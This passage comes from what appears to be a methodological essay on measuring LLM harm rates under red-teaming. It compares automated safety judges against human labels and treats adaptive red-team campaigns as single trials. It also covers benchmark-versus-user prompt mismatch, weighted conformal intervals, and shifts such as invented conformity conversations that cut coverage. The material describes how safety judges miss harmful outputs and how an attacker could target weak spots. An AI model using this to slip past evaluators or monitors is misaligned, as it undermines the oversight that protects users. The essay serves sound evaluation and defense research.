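| Evaluator | Responses flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right | Same, at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 6.5% | 85% | 2.7% | 60% | 3% |
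| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | 0.6% |

OpenAI Moderation misses 35 successes and adds 45 false ones. These errors largely cancel in the overall rate, which is within a percentage point of the human rate even though nearly four in five of the flags are wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge labels individual outputs correctly.

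The choice of evaluator also changed which model looked safer. Based on human labels, the success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. For Llama 3, the two automated evaluators differed by 5.8 percentage points, more than the width of the 95% Wilson interval around the human-labelled rate (3.4% to 7.2%). The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 labelled successes for Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 for Llama 3, mostly because it missed misinformation. Using error rates measured on one of these models to correct the other's success rate would therefore have given a bad estimate.

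Some disagreements between evaluators come from different definitions of harm, which neither better accuracy nor a statistical correction would reconcile. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody. The cutoff matters too. On a scale from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state their criterion, publish the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and consider reporting results under more than one evaluator. They treat their own labels as a reference point instead of the truth because the labels came from one person.

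### A campaign as one trial

An adaptive red-teamer bases each probe on the earlier replies, so the whole campaign, from the first probe until the red-teamer succeeds or gives up, counts as one trial. The responses within a campaign aren't even exchangeable. If the red-teamer stops at the first success, for example, three harmless responses can come before a harmful one but not after it.

According to Kaur, a true repetition of a campaign has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Campaigns run by two experts who share notes are therefore not independent.

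Suppose 20 independent campaigns of 100 probes each all fail. The exact 95% upper limit on the success rate of such a campaign is 13.9%. If the evaluators wrongly counted the probes as 2,000 independent trials, they would report a limit of 0.15%. The 13.9% applies to campaigns of that length by operators of similar skill, and a more patient attacker may succeed more often. Evaluators could also put a conformal lower bound on the number of probes before the first success, but 90% coverage would require at least nine campaigns.

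### Test prompts and users' prompts

A test that finds no harmful outputs bounds the harm rate only for the distribution that produced its prompts. Suppose one kind of request always produces a harmful output and makes up 0.01% of the test distribution but 5% of what users send. A sample of 300 test prompts would include no such request 97% of the time. The upper limit of 1% would then be correct for the test distribution, but the harm rate for users would be at least 5%. No interval computed from the test prompts alone can rule out such a mismatch.

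Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Two ways of turning text into numbers gave similar results. Prompts in the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so agreement between them is weak evidence about a wider population.

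The comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though nobody designed them to. The queries provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks. AdvBench could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what attackers send. Similarity of wording is also an indirect measure, because similarly worded prompts can have very different harm probabilities, as rewordings of a single request have shown.

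### Reweighting the calibration prompts

If evaluators know how the mix of prompts will change, they can adjust a conformal interval for it. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration prompt the weight

w(x) = frequency of x among future prompts / frequency of x in the pool.

The upper limit for a new prompt is the smallest count c for which

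Σ (prompts with counts up to c) w(xᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) × [Σ (all calibration prompts) w(xᵢ) + w(x_new)].

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. In the running example, suppose again that users' prompts are 90% low severity, 9% medium and 1% high, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% in the pool. The weights are then 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The 90% and 95% limits stay at 1 and 2, but the 99% limit rises from 12 to 18 because the two prompts with 18 harmful responses are both low severity and now have more weight.

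The method works only under three conditions. The evaluators must know the weights or estimate them well. Every kind of future prompt must have some chance of appearing in the pool. And for a given kind of prompt, the number of harmful outputs must have the same distribution for future prompts as for those in the pool, an assumption statisticians call covariate shift. In the example, the third condition means that users' low-severity prompts must be as likely to produce harmful outputs as the evaluators' are, which is doubtful if the evaluators wrote theirs to provoke the model.

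The second condition is also hard to meet. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that estimates of the weights become unstable when the two distributions barely overlap. Large weights make the intervals useless even if the estimates are right. In the example, the weights add up to 300, so a new prompt with a weight above 33 would account for more than a tenth of the total and have no 90% limit below 20.

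### Shifts that weights can't repair

A model's behaviour can change even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets on four open models answering multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage did not fall when the other participants disagreed among themselves.

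Coverage fell much further on some questions than it did on average. For a predictor that combined the four models, the misleading conversation reduced coverage from 87% to 47% on the least certain questions that the prediction sets still usually covered. An attacker who did not know the answers could choose the least certain tenth of questions and cut their coverage from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only to 86%.

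Weighting can't help here, because the questions are equally frequent before and after the change, so every weight is 1. Evaluators could treat the conversation as part of the prompt, but an attacker who chooses the conversation can change it after the evaluators estimate the weights. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90%, but it raised the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options and requires knowing the attack in advance. These were quiz questions, not harmful requests, but the number of harmful outputs for a prompt may also depend on the system prompt, the earlier conversation or what other agents have written.

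Calibrating each group separately may also fail when the test data differ from the calibration data. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three image classifiers on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Overall coverage was about 86% against a 90% target, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of classes and zero for the worst ones. With 50 images per class, coverage below 70% would almost never happen by chance.

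Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst coverage on photographs from about 20% to more than 50%, but left the share of badly covered classes on sketches almost unchanged. The thresholds that worked for photographs were nearly unrelated to those needed for sketches, and no measurement on photographs identified the classes that would fail on sketches. New labels from the sketches helped substantially. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without such labels, no method can find the right threshold for every class under an unrestricted shift.

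Severity strata are easier to handle than 1,000 classes because there are only a few of them and evaluators can grade a prompt before the model answers. Evaluators could draw a few dozen recent prompts from each stratum every month and set new limits.

### A claim about a stated pool and judge

Defenders of sampling intervals can reply that a limited claim is still useful. In the running example, the evaluators could write that between 7% and 14% of prompts sampled in a stated way would produce at least one response in 20 that a named version of the judge flags. Another team could check that claim, and it remains true even if the judge's definition of harm is poor. The conformal limits likewise still hold as predictions of how many responses the judge will flag.

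Such claims are less useful for comparing models, because the judge may make different mistakes on each, as the HarmBench classifier did.

Sampling error is the main uncertainty for some quantities but not others. In the example, 15 false flags would change the harm rate by much less than the width of its interval, which is 0.9% to 3.1% after allowing for clustering, but they matter more than sampling error for the harmful-prompt share. In the high-severity stratum, the upper limit of 9.5% assumes that the judge misses nothing. The limit rises only to 10.6% if the judge detects 90% of the prompts that draw harm, but to 48% if it detects 20%, about the share of defect patterns that the judge in *Catching One in Five* found. Having people read the 600 responses would remove most of the doubt about missed harm, but it would not show that the 30 prompts resemble the requests a determined attacker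 would send.
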